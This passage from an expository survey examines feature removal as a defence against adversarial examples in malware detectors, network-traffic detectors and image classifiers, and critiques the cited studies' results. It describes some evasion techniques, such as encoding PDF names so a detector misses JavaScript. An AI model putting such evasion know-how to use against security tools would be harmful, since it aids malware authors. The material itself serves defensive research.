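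Meymani and Razavi-Far acknowledge that the score measures relative improvement and conclude that no method helps every classifier against every attack. They leave evasion attacks to future work, so their favourable results for mutual information don't conflict with those of Grosse and colleagues, who studied an evasion attack in which the attacker chose which entries to add to each app.

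## Removing features by domain knowledge

Calculating variance and mutual information doesn't require knowing what the features mean. Someone who knows the field can also judge which features have no bearing on the true class, such as the brightness of a corner pixel in an image of a digit, and which ones an attacker could easily change and still have a working attack.

Only the judgement about the attacker concerns security directly, and it can justify removing an informative feature with a high variance. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of whether a PDF file lists an author. A missing author can be a good sign of malware simply because attackers are lazy. Suppose that 90% of harmless files and 20% of malicious ones list an author, and that half of all files are malicious.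 The feature then has 0.40 bits of mutual information with the class and a variance of almost 0.25, the highest possible for a yes/no feature. A variance filter and a mutual information ranking would both keep it, although an attacker can defeat it by typing in a name.

In the two-class model, each feature gets its own budget ε, based on a judgement of how much the attacker can change it. The rule for the best weights under a dense attack stays the same. If the attacker can't change a feature at all, even feature B, its ε is zero, so it keeps its full weight and is harmless.

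### Features with no bearing on the class

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016) argue in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* that one irrelevant feature is enough to make an accurate classifier vulnerable. They compare the classifier with an oracle, which is whatever determines the true class, such as a person looking at an image. Both extract features from the input and then apply a simple rule to them. Each also has its own measure of distance between inputs, based on the features it uses.

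An adversarial example is then an altered input that stays close to the original by the oracle's distance and keeps the same true class, but gets a different label from the classifier. A classifier f is "strong-robust" if, for almost all pairs of inputs x and x′,

P( f(x) = f(x′), given that o(x) = o(x′) and d(x, x′) < δ ) > 1 − η

where o is the oracle, d is its distance, and δ and η are small numbers.

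The central theorem covers classifiers whose predictions stay constant in a small region around almost every input. Such a classifier is strong-robust exactly when inputs that are close according to the oracle are also close according to the classifier. An irrelevant feature breaks this condition, because an attacker can change it by any amount without adding to the oracle's distance. Wang and colleagues conclude that a classifier with all the relevant features and one irrelevant one can be very accurate but can never be strong-robust. A classifier with only some of the relevant features is strong-robust but inaccurate.

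The proof wrongly assumes that two inputs far apart by the classifier's distance must get different labels, but two very different eights can both get the label "eight". A classifier that extracts an irrelevant feature and gives it zero weight is not vulnerable through that feature. If the weight is not zero, the danger depends on how far the feature can move. In a linear classifier, a feature without limits can flip any prediction, but a pixel's brightness stays between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier uses feature A and one irrelevant pixel that is normally blank and has a weight of 1. Filling the pixel with ink raises the error for one class from 2.3% to 6.7%, so serious damage takes many such pixels.

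Wang and colleagues also conclude that a classifier with exactly the oracle's features is strong-robust, whichever standard distance the classifier and the oracle each use. This holds only for sufficiently small changes, not for a fixed budget. Suppose a person and a classifier use the same two features, A and B. The person judges inputs by the sum of the two, while the classifier gives them the weights that are best on clean data, 4 and 125. An attack that moves each feature by 0.1 changes the person's verdict on only about 3% of inputs, but the classifier gets 80% of inputs wrong. Deleting irrelevant features therefore doesn't protect a classifier that gives too much weight to a relevant one.

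The argument also requires someone to know which features are relevant. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle's features are hard to obtain in most applications. For images, they point to research on how the brain processes what we see, but this doesn't yield a list of pixels to delete. For malware, the oracle can be a sandbox, which runs a suspicious file in an isolated virtual machine and records what it does. A sandbox can show whether an altered file is still malicious, but not which features make it so. It is also slow, which is why faster detectors are useful.

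Even a feature that is correctly judged irrelevant may be worth keeping, like the background pixel that helped a classifier correct for lighting.

### Features that malware needs

Tong and colleagues define a conserved feature as one that an attacker can't change by itself without breaking the malware, such as the entry in a PDF file that runs a script when someone opens the file.

To identify these features, they deleted each object in a malicious PDF in turn and ran the result in a sandbox. If the file still behaved maliciously, the corresponding feature was not conserved. They then replaced each remaining object with one from a harmless file and repeated the test. They combined the results from different files by dropping a feature if the files where it was dispensable outnumbered the files where it was necessary by at least three to one.

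One detector that Tong and colleagues tested, SL2013, is an SVM with a radial kernel and 6,087 yes/no features, each recording whether a file contains a particular path through its structure. Only eight of these features were conserved. They trained a second detector on those eight and attacked both with EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious PDF. EvadeML uses the detector's scores to choose the most promising variants and a sandbox to check that they still work. The full detector withstood the attack on 16 of 100 malicious files, and the eight-feature detector withstood it on all 100.

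EvadeML could adapt to the reduced detector by querying it. But Tong and colleagues had chosen the eight features by deleting and replacing objects and checking the results in the same sandbox. EvadeML makes the same kinds of change, so these features were almost certain to survive its attack.

Accuracy on unaltered files fell substantially. At a setting where the eight-feature detector raised false alarms on 4% of harmless files, it missed 11% of the malware. A detector that checked only for JavaScript missed 14% at the same false alarm rate. Tong and colleagues consider both impractical.

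This experiment removed 6,079 features regardless of how much they varied. One of the features it kept hardly varies at all, because it records whether the file has a page structure, and practically every PDF has one. Automatic selection would not have found the same set. When Tong and colleagues used the lasso to select eight features, only three were conserved, and the resulting detector was easy to evade. The lasso had to keep 510 features before it included all eight conserved ones.

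Tong and colleagues therefore recommend a different use of conserved features. They keep every feature and retrain the detector on simulated attacks that may change anything except the conserved ones. They tested this on SL2013 and on Hidost, a later version with 961 features. The table gives the share of malicious files on which each detector withstood EvadeML:

| Detector | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
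| Original | 16% | 2% |
| Retrained, simulated attack may change any feature | 62% | 70% |
| Retrained, all conserved features fixed | 87% | 100% |
| Retrained, only JavaScript features fixed | 100% | 53% |

The last row shows the choice an expert would naturally make. It was the better choice for SL2013 but much worse for Hidost. With all conserved features fixed, detection of unaltered malware stayed close to its original level. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one, was above 99.9% for SL2013 and about 99.8% for Hidost.

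PDFRate, another detector, became more robust without losing any features. It uses 135 measurements, such as keyword counts. When Tong and colleagues replaced each measurement with a yes/no feature recording whether it was zero, resistance to the EvadeML attack rose from 2% to 100%, and the AUC stayed above 99.9%. One likely reason is that an attacker can keep raising a count but can switch a yes/no feature only once. A stronger attack that imitates harmless files still sometimes evaded the modified detector.

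### Expert and automatic selection on Windows malware

In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) compared an expert's selection of features with an automatic one. They chose 40 features that are hard to change without the malware's source code, such as the number of sections in a program and the number of functions it imports. They also included signs of tampering, such as a missing digital signature. The standard alternative, EMBER, has several thousand features.

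Their automatic method starts from EMBER and 1,033 examples of attacked malware. It keeps only the features that none of the attacks lowered. This rule is based on the guarantee that if an attacker can only raise features, and a detector's malware score never falls when a feature rises, then no attack can make malware look harmless.

The rule also explains why some natural features are fragile. An attacker may find it hard to remove suspicious text from a program but can easily add harmless text. If 50 of a program's 1,000 text strings are suspicious, adding 4,000 harmless ones cuts the suspicious share from 5% to 1% but leaves the number at 50. A designer should therefore remove the share of suspicious strings from the feature set and keep the number.

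Gimenez and colleagues trained on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 harmless programs. They then ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs that each detector had caught. "Robustness" in the table is the share of these programs for which all eight attacks failed:

| Features and training | Random forest, AUC | Random forest, robustness | Boosted trees, AUC | Boosted trees, robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
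| All EMBER features | 96.2% | 81% | 97.5% | 75% |
| 40 features chosen by experts | 94.6% | 98.5% | 92.3% | 99% |
| EMBER features chosen automatically | 95.2% | 100% | 93.8% | 100% |
| All EMBER features, adversarial training | 97.6% | about 95% | 97.6% | about 95% |

(Boosted trees are decision trees trained one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.)

Both kinds of selection gave more robustness than adversarial training but, unlike adversarial training, weakened detection. Automatic selection did slightly better than the experts on both robustness and detection, though the difference in robustness was only two or three programs out of 200. Zero successful attacks in 200 is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%.

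The attacks could adapt to each detector's output, but they didn't use any knowledge of which features were missing. The attacked examples used for selection and the attacks in the test appear to come from the same software package, so the experiment doesn't show how well the selected features would work against a new kind of attack. The guarantee doesn't apply to the ordinary random forest and boosted trees in the table, because their scores can fall when a feature rises. Boosted trees that meet the guarantee's condition had an AUC of only 76.2% on the expert features.

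Gimenez and colleagues don't report the variances of the deleted features, and neither selection method used variance. The automatic method removed nearly all the features that describe a program's bytes and text strings, which vary widely between programs. The experts kept signs of tampering that are probably rare in ordinary programs and so have low variance.

Some fragile features are useful in combination. Suppose an attacker can replace a call to one Windows function, CreateFile, with an equivalent call to CreateFileEx. This lowers one function's call count by 1 and raises the other's by 1, so their sum stays the same. Gimenez and colleagues built a neural network, ERDALT, that learns such combinations from attacked examples. It had a robustness of 96% and an AUC of 93.0%, compared with 82% and 91.6% for an ordinary network. Wang and colleagues had pointed to a similar method for spam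 filters, in which groups of equivalent words replace individual words as features.

### Botnets and network floods

Detectors of malicious network traffic often use flows, which summarise a connection by measures such as its duration and the amount of data sent. *Evading botnet detectors based on flows and random forest with adversarial samples* (Apruzzese and Colajanni, 2018) tested a random forest that detects botnets, or networks of hijacked computers, and found that attackers could easily evade it by making slight, targeted changes to the traffic. A hijacked computer can wait a little longer or send a few extra bytes and still do its work. Removing the features an attacker can easily change would therefore mean removing duration and data volume, but a flow contains little else for a detector to use.

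Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues report that most existing defences make detectors worse when there is no attack. To protect botnet detectors, they propose a system that automatically generates realistic attack samples.

In *Feature Vulnerability and Robustness Assessment against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, McCarthy, Andriotis and colleagues (2021) removed features from a detector that separates ordinary traffic from distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with requests from many machines. They repeatedly attacked the detector with FGSM, removed the feature that the attack had changed most, and retrained the detector. Accuracy under attack rose from 59% to 79%, and accuracy on unaltered traffic stayed at 100%.

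The attack had full access to each reduced detector, which makes this a fairer test than one with a fixed set of attacked inputs. But a stronger attack than FGSM might cause more errors. The results also varied widely between the five training runs, with standard deviations of 15 and 8 percentage points. McCarthy and colleagues chose the number of features that gave the best accuracy under attack and did not compare their selection with a random selection of the same size. Removing features at random can also lower the error under attack, as in the example with 784 equally good features.

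It is also unclear what their ranking measures. Standard FGSM moves every feature by the same amount, yet some features changed more than others, and McCarthy and colleagues don't explain why. Some values may already have been near the end of their permitted range, so they couldn't move the full amount.

A large change under FGSM doesn't mean that a real attacker could make it. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that some features, such as the destination port, must stay fixed for the traffic to reach its target. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, add that features often depend on one another, as a total depends on its parts. An attack that ignores these limits can lead a designer to delete a feature that no attacker could change, which loses information without adding security.

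McCarthy and colleagues did not select features by variance either, but their data resemble the earlier example of a narrow and a wide class. *Methods for Improving Robustness against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (McCarthy, 2023) shows that the features vary less in flood traffic than in ordinary traffic, and that the two distributions overlap. An attacker can therefore alter flood traffic and keep each feature within its normal range.

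### When the judgement is wrong

Suppose a classifier can use feature A, with a half-gap of 1, and a weaker feature E, with a half-gap of 0.5. Both have a spread of 0.5. An expert believes that attackers can shift A by 1.5 but can't change E, and therefore deletes A. The table compares the errors if the expert is right with those if attackers can instead shift E by 1 but can't change A:

| Features used | Clean error | Attacked error, expert right | Attacked error, expert wrong |
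|---|---|---|---|
| A and E | 1.3% | 67% | 9% |
| E alone | 16% | 16% | 84% |
| A alone | 2.3% | 84% | 2.3% |

If the expert is right, deleting A lowers the error under attack from 67% to 16%. If the expert is wrong, deleting A raises it from 9% to 84%, because the classifier then depends entirely on the feature that attackers can change. The Android detector limited to manifest entries also relied only on features that attackers can change.

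Tong and colleagues produced the same failure with a method that requires no knowledge of the classifier. The PDF format allows any letter in a name to be written as a numerical code, and they rewrote seven names this way, including "JavaScript". A PDF reader still runs the script, but the software that extracts features for PDFRate no longer recognises the name and records the feature as absent. A detector that used only the four conserved features of the yes/no version of PDFRate then missed every malicious file. The malware did still need its script, as judged, but it was a mistake to assume that the feature would always register it.

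Another attack hid scripts in parts of the file for which SL2013 and Hidost have no features. In a substantial share of cases, it evaded the detectors restricted to conserved features.

Attackers' abilities can also differ from what the expert assumed. The 40 features in the Windows study are hard to change only for someone without the malware's source code. An attacker with the code can, for example, remove imported functions, which lowers a count that the guarantee assumes can only rise.

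Keeping the other features limits the damage from such mistakes. Tong and colleagues retrained the yes/no version of PDFRate on all 135 features, with the conserved ones fixed. When they attacked it with the rewritten names, it still caught 98% of the malicious files. The version retrained with no features fixed caught all of them.

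## Removing directions and learned features in image networks

An expert can list the keywords that a malicious PDF needs, but nobody can list the pixels in a photograph that are irrelevant to what it shows. A dog can be anywhere in the frame, so the same pixel shows dog in some photographs and grass in others, and its average brightness is about the same in photographs of dogs as in photographs of ships. Nearly every pixel also varies a lot between photographs. Scoring pixels one at a time, by variance or by mutual information, therefore gives little basis for choosing which to remove.

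In photographs, the features that hardly vary are combinations of pixels. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a spread of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.98. After division by √2, which keeps the length of a step unchanged, their sum has a spread of 0.35 and their difference has a spread of only 0.035. An attacker who brightens one pixel by 0.05 and darkens the other by 0.05 moves each pixel by a fifth of its spread, but moves the difference by two of its spreads. A variance filter would keep both pixels, so it would not remove their difference.

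Researchers studying image classifiers have therefore tried instead to remove principal components of the images, features that a network has learned, and patterns in the training data.

### Dropping low-variance components

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, train a classifier on only the first few principal components of the data. Their reasoning matches the weight formula m/s², which gives the largest weights to the least variable of several equally informative components. In a linear SVM they trained on MNIST, many components with very low variance had large weights. The first component was an exception, since it varies the most but also had the largest weight, because it lies close to the line between the class averages.

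Removing a low-variance component can greatly increase the distance to the boundary with little loss of clean accuracy. Suppose ten independent components each have m equal to s, where s is 1 for nine of them and 0.05 for the tenth. With the best weights for clean data, the average straight-line distance to the boundary is 0.49. Removing the tenth component increases that distance to 3, while the clean error rises only from 0.08% to 0.13%.

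Bhagoji and colleagues tested the defence with attackers who knew about it. "Attack success" in the table is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack flips:

| Classifier and data | Components kept | Length of perturbation | Attack success, all components | Attack success, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, digits | 80 of 784 | 0.5 | 99% | 20% |
| Small neural network, digits | 40 of 784 | 1.0 | 65% | 30% |
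| Small neural network, digits | 40 of 784 | 1.5 | 90% | 64% |
| Linear SVM, phone sensors | 70 of 561 | 0.5 | 77% | 48% |

(The sensor data record which of six activities, such as walking or lying down, a phone's owner is engaged in.)

Clean accuracy fell from 91.5% to 90.6% for the SVM on digits, from 97.5% to 96.7% for the network, and from 96.7% to 94.4% on the sensor data. In their summary of results, Bhagoji and colleagues give a loss of 0.22 percentage points for the SVM on digits. This appears to be a mistake, since they report that loss elsewhere for the neural network with 80 components.

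Another test used attackers who didn't know about the defence and built their images against the original SVM. With changes of length 0.5, they flipped only 2% of the digits, a tenth as many as the informed attacker did. Testing only uninformed attackers would have made the defence look nearly perfect.

Anti-whitening is a gentler version that keeps every component but exaggerates the differences in their variance. Whitening, which made Tanay and Griffin's classifier so fragile, gives every component the same variance. Anti-whitening does the reverse by multiplying each component by a power of its own spread. A component with a tenth of another's spread has a hundredth after the mildest version and a thousandth after the next. The classifier can still use that component, but only with a very large weight, which penalties on large weights discourage. Against a simple gradient attack of length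 1.5, the small network lost 34% of its correct answers with anti-whitening and 39% with 40 components. Its clean accuracy was also higher with anti-whitening (97.3% versus 96.7%). Shrinking the influence of low-variance components therefore did slightly better here than deleting them. This is expected when the attacker is limited by straight-line distance, because the best weights against such an attacker are rarely zero.

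### Carlini and Wagner's re-test

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-examined ten proposed defences, most of them detectors of adversarial examples, including the one based on principal components. They trained 26 copies of the small network on digits, keeping between 9 and 784 components, and attacked each with full knowledge of the defence. The network with 25 components was the hardest to fool, requiring perturbations nearly three times the length of those needed to fool the network with all 784.

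So the re-test confirmed that dropping components helps this kind of network. Carlini and Wagner still called the defence insecure, because almost any ordinary convolutional network with no defence was harder to fool than the best of the 26. The convolutional network was also more accurate, at 99.5%, so a designer who gives up convolution to use principal components loses both robustness and accuracy.

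They then tried to combine the two by training a convolutional network on images rebuilt from only their leading components. With at least 25 components, the network reached 99% accuracy but was no more robust than one trained on the original images.

Bhagoji and colleagues had found only a marginal gain with a convolutional network, and suggested that the reduction destroys local detail that such networks need. This can't be the whole explanation, since the network in the re-test classified the simplified pictures almost as well as the originals. The convolutional network may also have had less of this weakness to begin with. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' convolutional network, unlike the fully connected networks that Melamed and colleagues analysed, became insensitive to patterns that were absent from its training images. If so, the dropped components would be ones that already had no effect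 on the network's output, and the attacker could still use all the components that did.

Hendrycks and Gimpel had proposed detecting adversarial images by their unusually large values on the low-variance components. In their re-test, Carlini and Wagner reproduced the effect on MNIST and traced it to the border of the image. The makers of the dataset placed each digit in the middle of a larger frame, so the outermost pixels are almost always blank. The last 74 of the 784 components consist mostly of these pixels and together hold less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. Ordinary attacks change these pixels slightly, and a detector can pick up the change. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border, they found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images. Even on MNIST, an attacker can leave the last components untouched and still fool the network. A year later, Izmailov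 and colleagues likewise found that attacks changed pixels near the edges but did not depend on them.

Discarding components may suit tasks that need less detail. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) argues this for novelty detectors, which learn what one class looks like and flag everything else. A novelty detector only has to describe its one class, so it can tolerate a drastic reduction that would remove some of the fine distinctions a photograph classifier needs to separate many classes. The paper reports high robustness to white-box attacks for these detectors.

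### Vulnerable channels

A convolutional layer applies a set of filters to the image, and the output of each filter is called a channel. Later layers combine the channels into more abstract features, and the last layer is usually a linear classifier that multiplies those features by weights. The earlier analysis of linear scores therefore applies to the last layer, but an attacker can change a learned feature only by changing the pixels. How far the feature can move depends on how all the earlier layers transform a small pixel change, so the budget ε for a learned feature has to be measured.

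Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured how much damage attacks do through particular channels. They ran a clean image and its attacked version through the same network, replaced a few of the clean image's channel activations with those from the attacked image, and then ran the rest of the network. In a CIFAR-10 network with 16 channels in its first layer, replacing the three most vulnerable channels lowered accuracy by 98 percentage points. Most other sets of three had only a marginal effect. Three quite different attacks did their damage through the same channels, though to different degrees.

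The vulnerable channels tended to be those whose filters have large weights, which fits the pattern of features with large weights doing the most harm. But Coppola and Lee didn't remove any channels, so their result doesn't show that a designer should delete the vulnerable ones. A large weight in the first layer may belong to a useful feature, and a network without the three channels might learn to rely just as heavily on others.

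Two earlier proposals did select learned features for removal. DeepCloak (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) compares the features of ordinary and attacked images just before the final classifier and masks those that differ most. Ozfatura and colleagues (2021) keep the features in the same layer whose values stay consistent when the input changes slightly. Unlike a variance filter, both rules take account of what an attacker can do. But they share a weakness with McCarthy and colleagues' selection of network-traffic features, because another attack may be able to change a feature that the first one doesn't change.

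### Masking by mutual information

Xu, Perin and Picek (2023), in *IB-RAR*, use mutual information to choose which channels to remove. Their method has two parts. The first changes the training objective, which becomes

(ordinary loss) + α · (information about the input) − β · (information about the class)

where the second and third terms add up the information held by the network's hidden layers. Training thus rewards layers that discard details of the image but keep whatever predicts the class. (Because mutual information is hard to compute for whole layers, they substitute a related measure of dependence.) The second part masks the 5% of channels in the last convolutional layer that reveal least about the class.

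Combined with adversarial training, the method gave gains of very different sizes. PGD in the table is projected gradient descent, with a budget of 8 of 255 levels per colour value:

| Network and data | Clean accuracy, before and after | Accuracy under PGD, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 75.0% → 76.2% | 42.5% → 45.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 75.1% → 75.1% | 45.2% → 45.6% |
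| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 39.9% → 37.7% | 9.7% → 16.6% |

Without adversarial training, VGG16 reached 35.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD attack when the new objective used only the network's most helpful layers, and 25.6% when it used all layers.

These numbers are not evidence for masking by itself, because they reflect the combined effect of the mask and the new objective. Xu, Perin and Picek treat the objective as a precondition for masking. They explain that in a normally trained network, the non-robust channels' mutual information with the class doesn't distinguish them clearly enough for the mask to select them reliably. This is expected from the example of feature B, because a useful non-robust feature reveals a great deal about the class, and a mask that removes the least informative channels leaves it in place.

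The tests used five standard attacks and one designed for this defence. Carlini–Wagner, one of the standard attacks, cut the accuracy of the adversarially trained VGG16 from 75.0% to 37.8%, but that of ResNet-18 only from 75.1% to 74.1%, although PGD reduced both networks to about the same level. The Carlini–Wagner attack probably wasn't working properly on ResNet-18, so its results there are weak evidence of robustness.

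### Keeping the most robust directions

Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, leave the training alone and edit the finished network. They take the features in its last hidden layer, find their principal components over the training set, and give each component a score for each class:

score = (variance along the component) × (weight of the component for that class)²

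For each class, they keep the components with the highest scores, and the final layer ignores the rest. Since this only replaces one set of weights with another, the edited network is as fast as the original. Many other defences that act after training adapt to each incoming image, which takes between 2 and 500 times as much computation. Singh and colleagues cite a review by Croce and colleagues, who found that most of these defences don't make the underlying network more robust.

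The edit's simplicity also makes it easier to test fairly, because an attacker with full knowledge of it can attack the edited network with the usual methods. Singh and colleagues report consistent gains under adaptive attacks and under attacks transferred from other networks, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two versions of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their tests include some of the most robust published models.

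Their theoretical argument starts from the definition of a robustly useful feature in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They derive a lower bound on how useful a set of directions remains after the worst perturbation. The bound is a term that depends on which directions are kept, minus a penalty for the attack. Because the penalty is the same for every set, the set that maximizes the bound is the one that contributes most on clean data, whatever the attacker's budget.

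With the best clean weights, 4 for feature A and 125 for feature B, A scores 4² × 1.25 = 20 and B scores 125² × 0.0029 = 45. The rule would therefore keep B first, although B causes nearly all the vulnerability. With the adversarially trained weights from the earlier example, 3.7 and 4.1, A scores 17 and B scores 0.05, so the rule discards B. In this example, the method removes the fragile feature only after adversarial training has reduced its weight.

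### Taking non-robust features out of the training data

A network may learn fragile features because they predict the class, so another approach is to change the training data so that they no longer do. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* describes a way to do this using a robust network, one that has already had adversarial training. For each training image, such as a frog, the method picks another image at random, perhaps a truck. It adjusts the truck image step by step until the activations in the robust network's last hidden layer match those for the frog, then labels the result "frog". Any feature that the robust network uses now has the value it had in the frog image. Other features keep roughly the values they had in the truck image, and because that image was chosen at random, they no longer predict the label.

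An ordinary network trained on this stripped version of CIFAR-10, without adversarial training, did well on unaltered test images and kept a substantial part of its accuracy under attack, though it fell short of the robust network that had guided the construction. As a control, the researchers built a second dataset the same way but with an ordinary network as the guide. A network trained on that dataset was also accurate on unaltered images but had almost no robustness. Since the procedure was otherwise identical, the difference must come from which features the guide uses.

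The opposite experiment keeps only the fragile features. The researchers chose a wrong class for each image, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it accordingly. To a person, the training set consists of mislabelled pictures. They then tested new networks on unaltered images with the right labels:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
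|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, wrong class fixed for each true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the stricter test. If every dog is labeled "cat", for example, the visible features of dogs go with the label "cat" throughout training, so relying on them would make the network misclassify real dogs. The network can classify real images correctly only by relying on the perturbations. A follow-up by Gabriel Goh found that a little of the accuracy in the middle row may come from robust features that the perturbations happened to strengthen.

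These features generalise to new images, so they aren't accidents of the training sample, as the weights on the 500 uninformative features were. They also help to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. The researchers trained five types of network on the perturbed images with fixed wrong labels. The types that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples built for the original network, which suggests that different networks pick up the same fragile features.

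The drawback of using the stripped dataset as a defence is that making it requires a robust network, so somebody has to do adversarial training first. The robust network selects the features, so no one has to judge them by their variance, mutual information or meaning.

Li, Wang and colleagues disputed the interpretation in a 2023 paper, "Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features". They found non-robust features much less useful than ordinary or robust ones in other kinds of training, including methods that learn from images without labels, and regard them as shortcuts that suit one way of training. They also found that networks trained normally on robust features were largely non-robust against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. If that holds, removing non-robust features from the data makes attacks harder but doesn't replace adversarial training, and some of the robustness first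 reported may have come from testing with weaker attacks.

The objection doesn't change the accuracies in the table. Ordinary classifiers do gain accuracy from learning these features, so removing them lowers accuracy. Jetley, Lord and Torr reached a similar conclusion in 2018 by studying the networks themselves. They found that the directions along which image networks are easiest to attack are largely the same ones the networks use to tell classes apart. Suppressing those directions reduces both vulnerability and accuracy. In the MNIST example, by contrast, the attacked border pixels held no useful information.

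### Adversarial training as selective removal

Adversarial training also removes features, but no one specifies which ones. In the Gaussian analysis described earlier, it reduces the weight of each feature according to its variance but sets none to exactly zero. In practice, it is unclear which features a trained network has dropped, because no one knows all the features in a photograph.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) built a task in which all the features are known. A small network compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. Because most features are zero in any given input, the network can store more than 20 of them by giving them overlapping codes, which is called superposition. Thirty features are strong, with values of up to 6. The other 70, which Elimadi calls non-robust, are weak, with values of up to 0.2. Elimadi trained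 one network normally and another on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs.

At each of four levels of sparsity, the adversarially trained network dropped all 70 weak features and no others. At the two highest levels, where a feature is active in 12% or 10% of inputs, the normally trained network kept all 100 features. So the network had enough capacity to represent the weak features, and it dropped them only because of the attacks used in training.

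The experiment's design made this striking match likely. A weak feature has 1/900 of a strong one's variance. The attacker could change an input by up to a tenth of the average input length. At the highest sparsity, that limit is about 0.9, more than four times the largest value a weak feature can have. So every weak feature was a low-variance feature in the sense used here, and a simple variance filter would have picked out the same 70. The task also has no classes, so the weak features can't be useful or useless for telling classes apart. The network also loses little by failing to reconstruct values that are always close to zero. Elimadi acknowledges that the setting only approximates the idea of non-robust features in classification and names real networks as the next step.

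In classification, the choice is harder because a fragile feature may be worth defending. Tanner and colleagues (2024) analysed adversarial training for linear classifiers whose features fall into groups that differ in usefulness and robustness. They found that some directions can be defended without losing accuracy, while defending others lowers it. They also found that it helps to defend the non-robust features during training, and that protecting them all equally is effective. Deleting every non-robust feature therefore gives up accuracy that a trained defence could have kept.

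### Features that several classes share

Under the 2018 claim, designers should be suspicious of features whose averages are similar across all classes. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* argues that features shared by only some classes, such as the wheels on cars and trucks, make networks more robust.

Whether a shared feature is useful depends on which classes the network must separate. A wheel detector has nearly the same average output for cars and trucks, so it is useless for telling them apart. In CIFAR-10, however, it separates both from the other eight classes. If its average is 1 for cars and trucks and 0 for the rest, the gap between those averages is as wide as for a feature that only one class has. A designer who compared only cars with trucks would delete the detector as uninformative, and the network would then mistake trucks for other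 classes, such as frogs, more often.

Wei, Guo and Wang, who wrote the paper, measured how much a network relies on such features. For attacked images of each class, they recorded how much every feature in the last hidden layer contributed to the correct class's score. They then calculated how similar these lists of contributions were for each pair of classes and added up the positive values. With ten classes, the total can't exceed 90. They followed it through 200 rounds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10:

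| Stage of training | Accuracy under attack | Total similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Round 10 | 36.9% | 16.7 |
| Most robust network | 47.8% | 25.6 |
| End of training | 42.5% | 9.0 |

The fall in accuracy towards the end is known as robust overfitting: the network keeps improving against attacks on its training images but gets worse against attacks on new ones. Wei, Guo and Wang attribute it to the network losing features that classes share. For example, a wheel raises the score for "truck" even when the picture shows a car, and late in training the network can reduce its remaining training loss only by ignoring wheels. It then recognises cars by the roof alone, and fails when an attack disturbs the roof. The same pattern appeared on other datasets and in another type of network. Training with softer labels, which might label a car as slightly "truck", largely prevented the falls in similarity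 and accuracy.

This evidence is correlational, because nobody tested how removing the shared features from a network, or forcing it to keep them, affects its robustness. Networks also memorise their training images in the later rounds, and that could reduce both numbers.

The paper supports the argument with the three-class model mentioned earlier, in which each class has its own feature and each pair of classes shares another. An active feature has average μ and spread σ, and an inactive one is zero. The attacker may move every feature by ε. One theorem shows that once ε exceeds a threshold, training drops the shared features but keeps the classes' own. Another shows that giving the shared features more weight, up to the weight of the classes' own features, always makes the correct class more likely to outscore another class under attack.

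The second theorem compares the correct class with one rival at a time, but a classifier has to beat both. For μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the threshold in the first theorem works out at ε = 0.36. The attacked error on either side of it is:

| Budget and comparison | Own features only | Own and shared features, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.25, against one rival | 16% | 8% |
| ε = 0.25, against both | 16% | 13% |
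| ε = 0.4, against one rival | 34% | 29% |
| ε = 0.4, against both | 34% | 43% |

At the smaller budget, the shared features help in both comparisons, and training keeps them. At the larger budget, they help against a single rival but do harm overall, because the correct class depends on two shared features and the attacker only needs to move the weaker one. Training therefore correctly drops them. In this model, as with features A to D, whether a feature is worth keeping depends on how far the attacker can move it.
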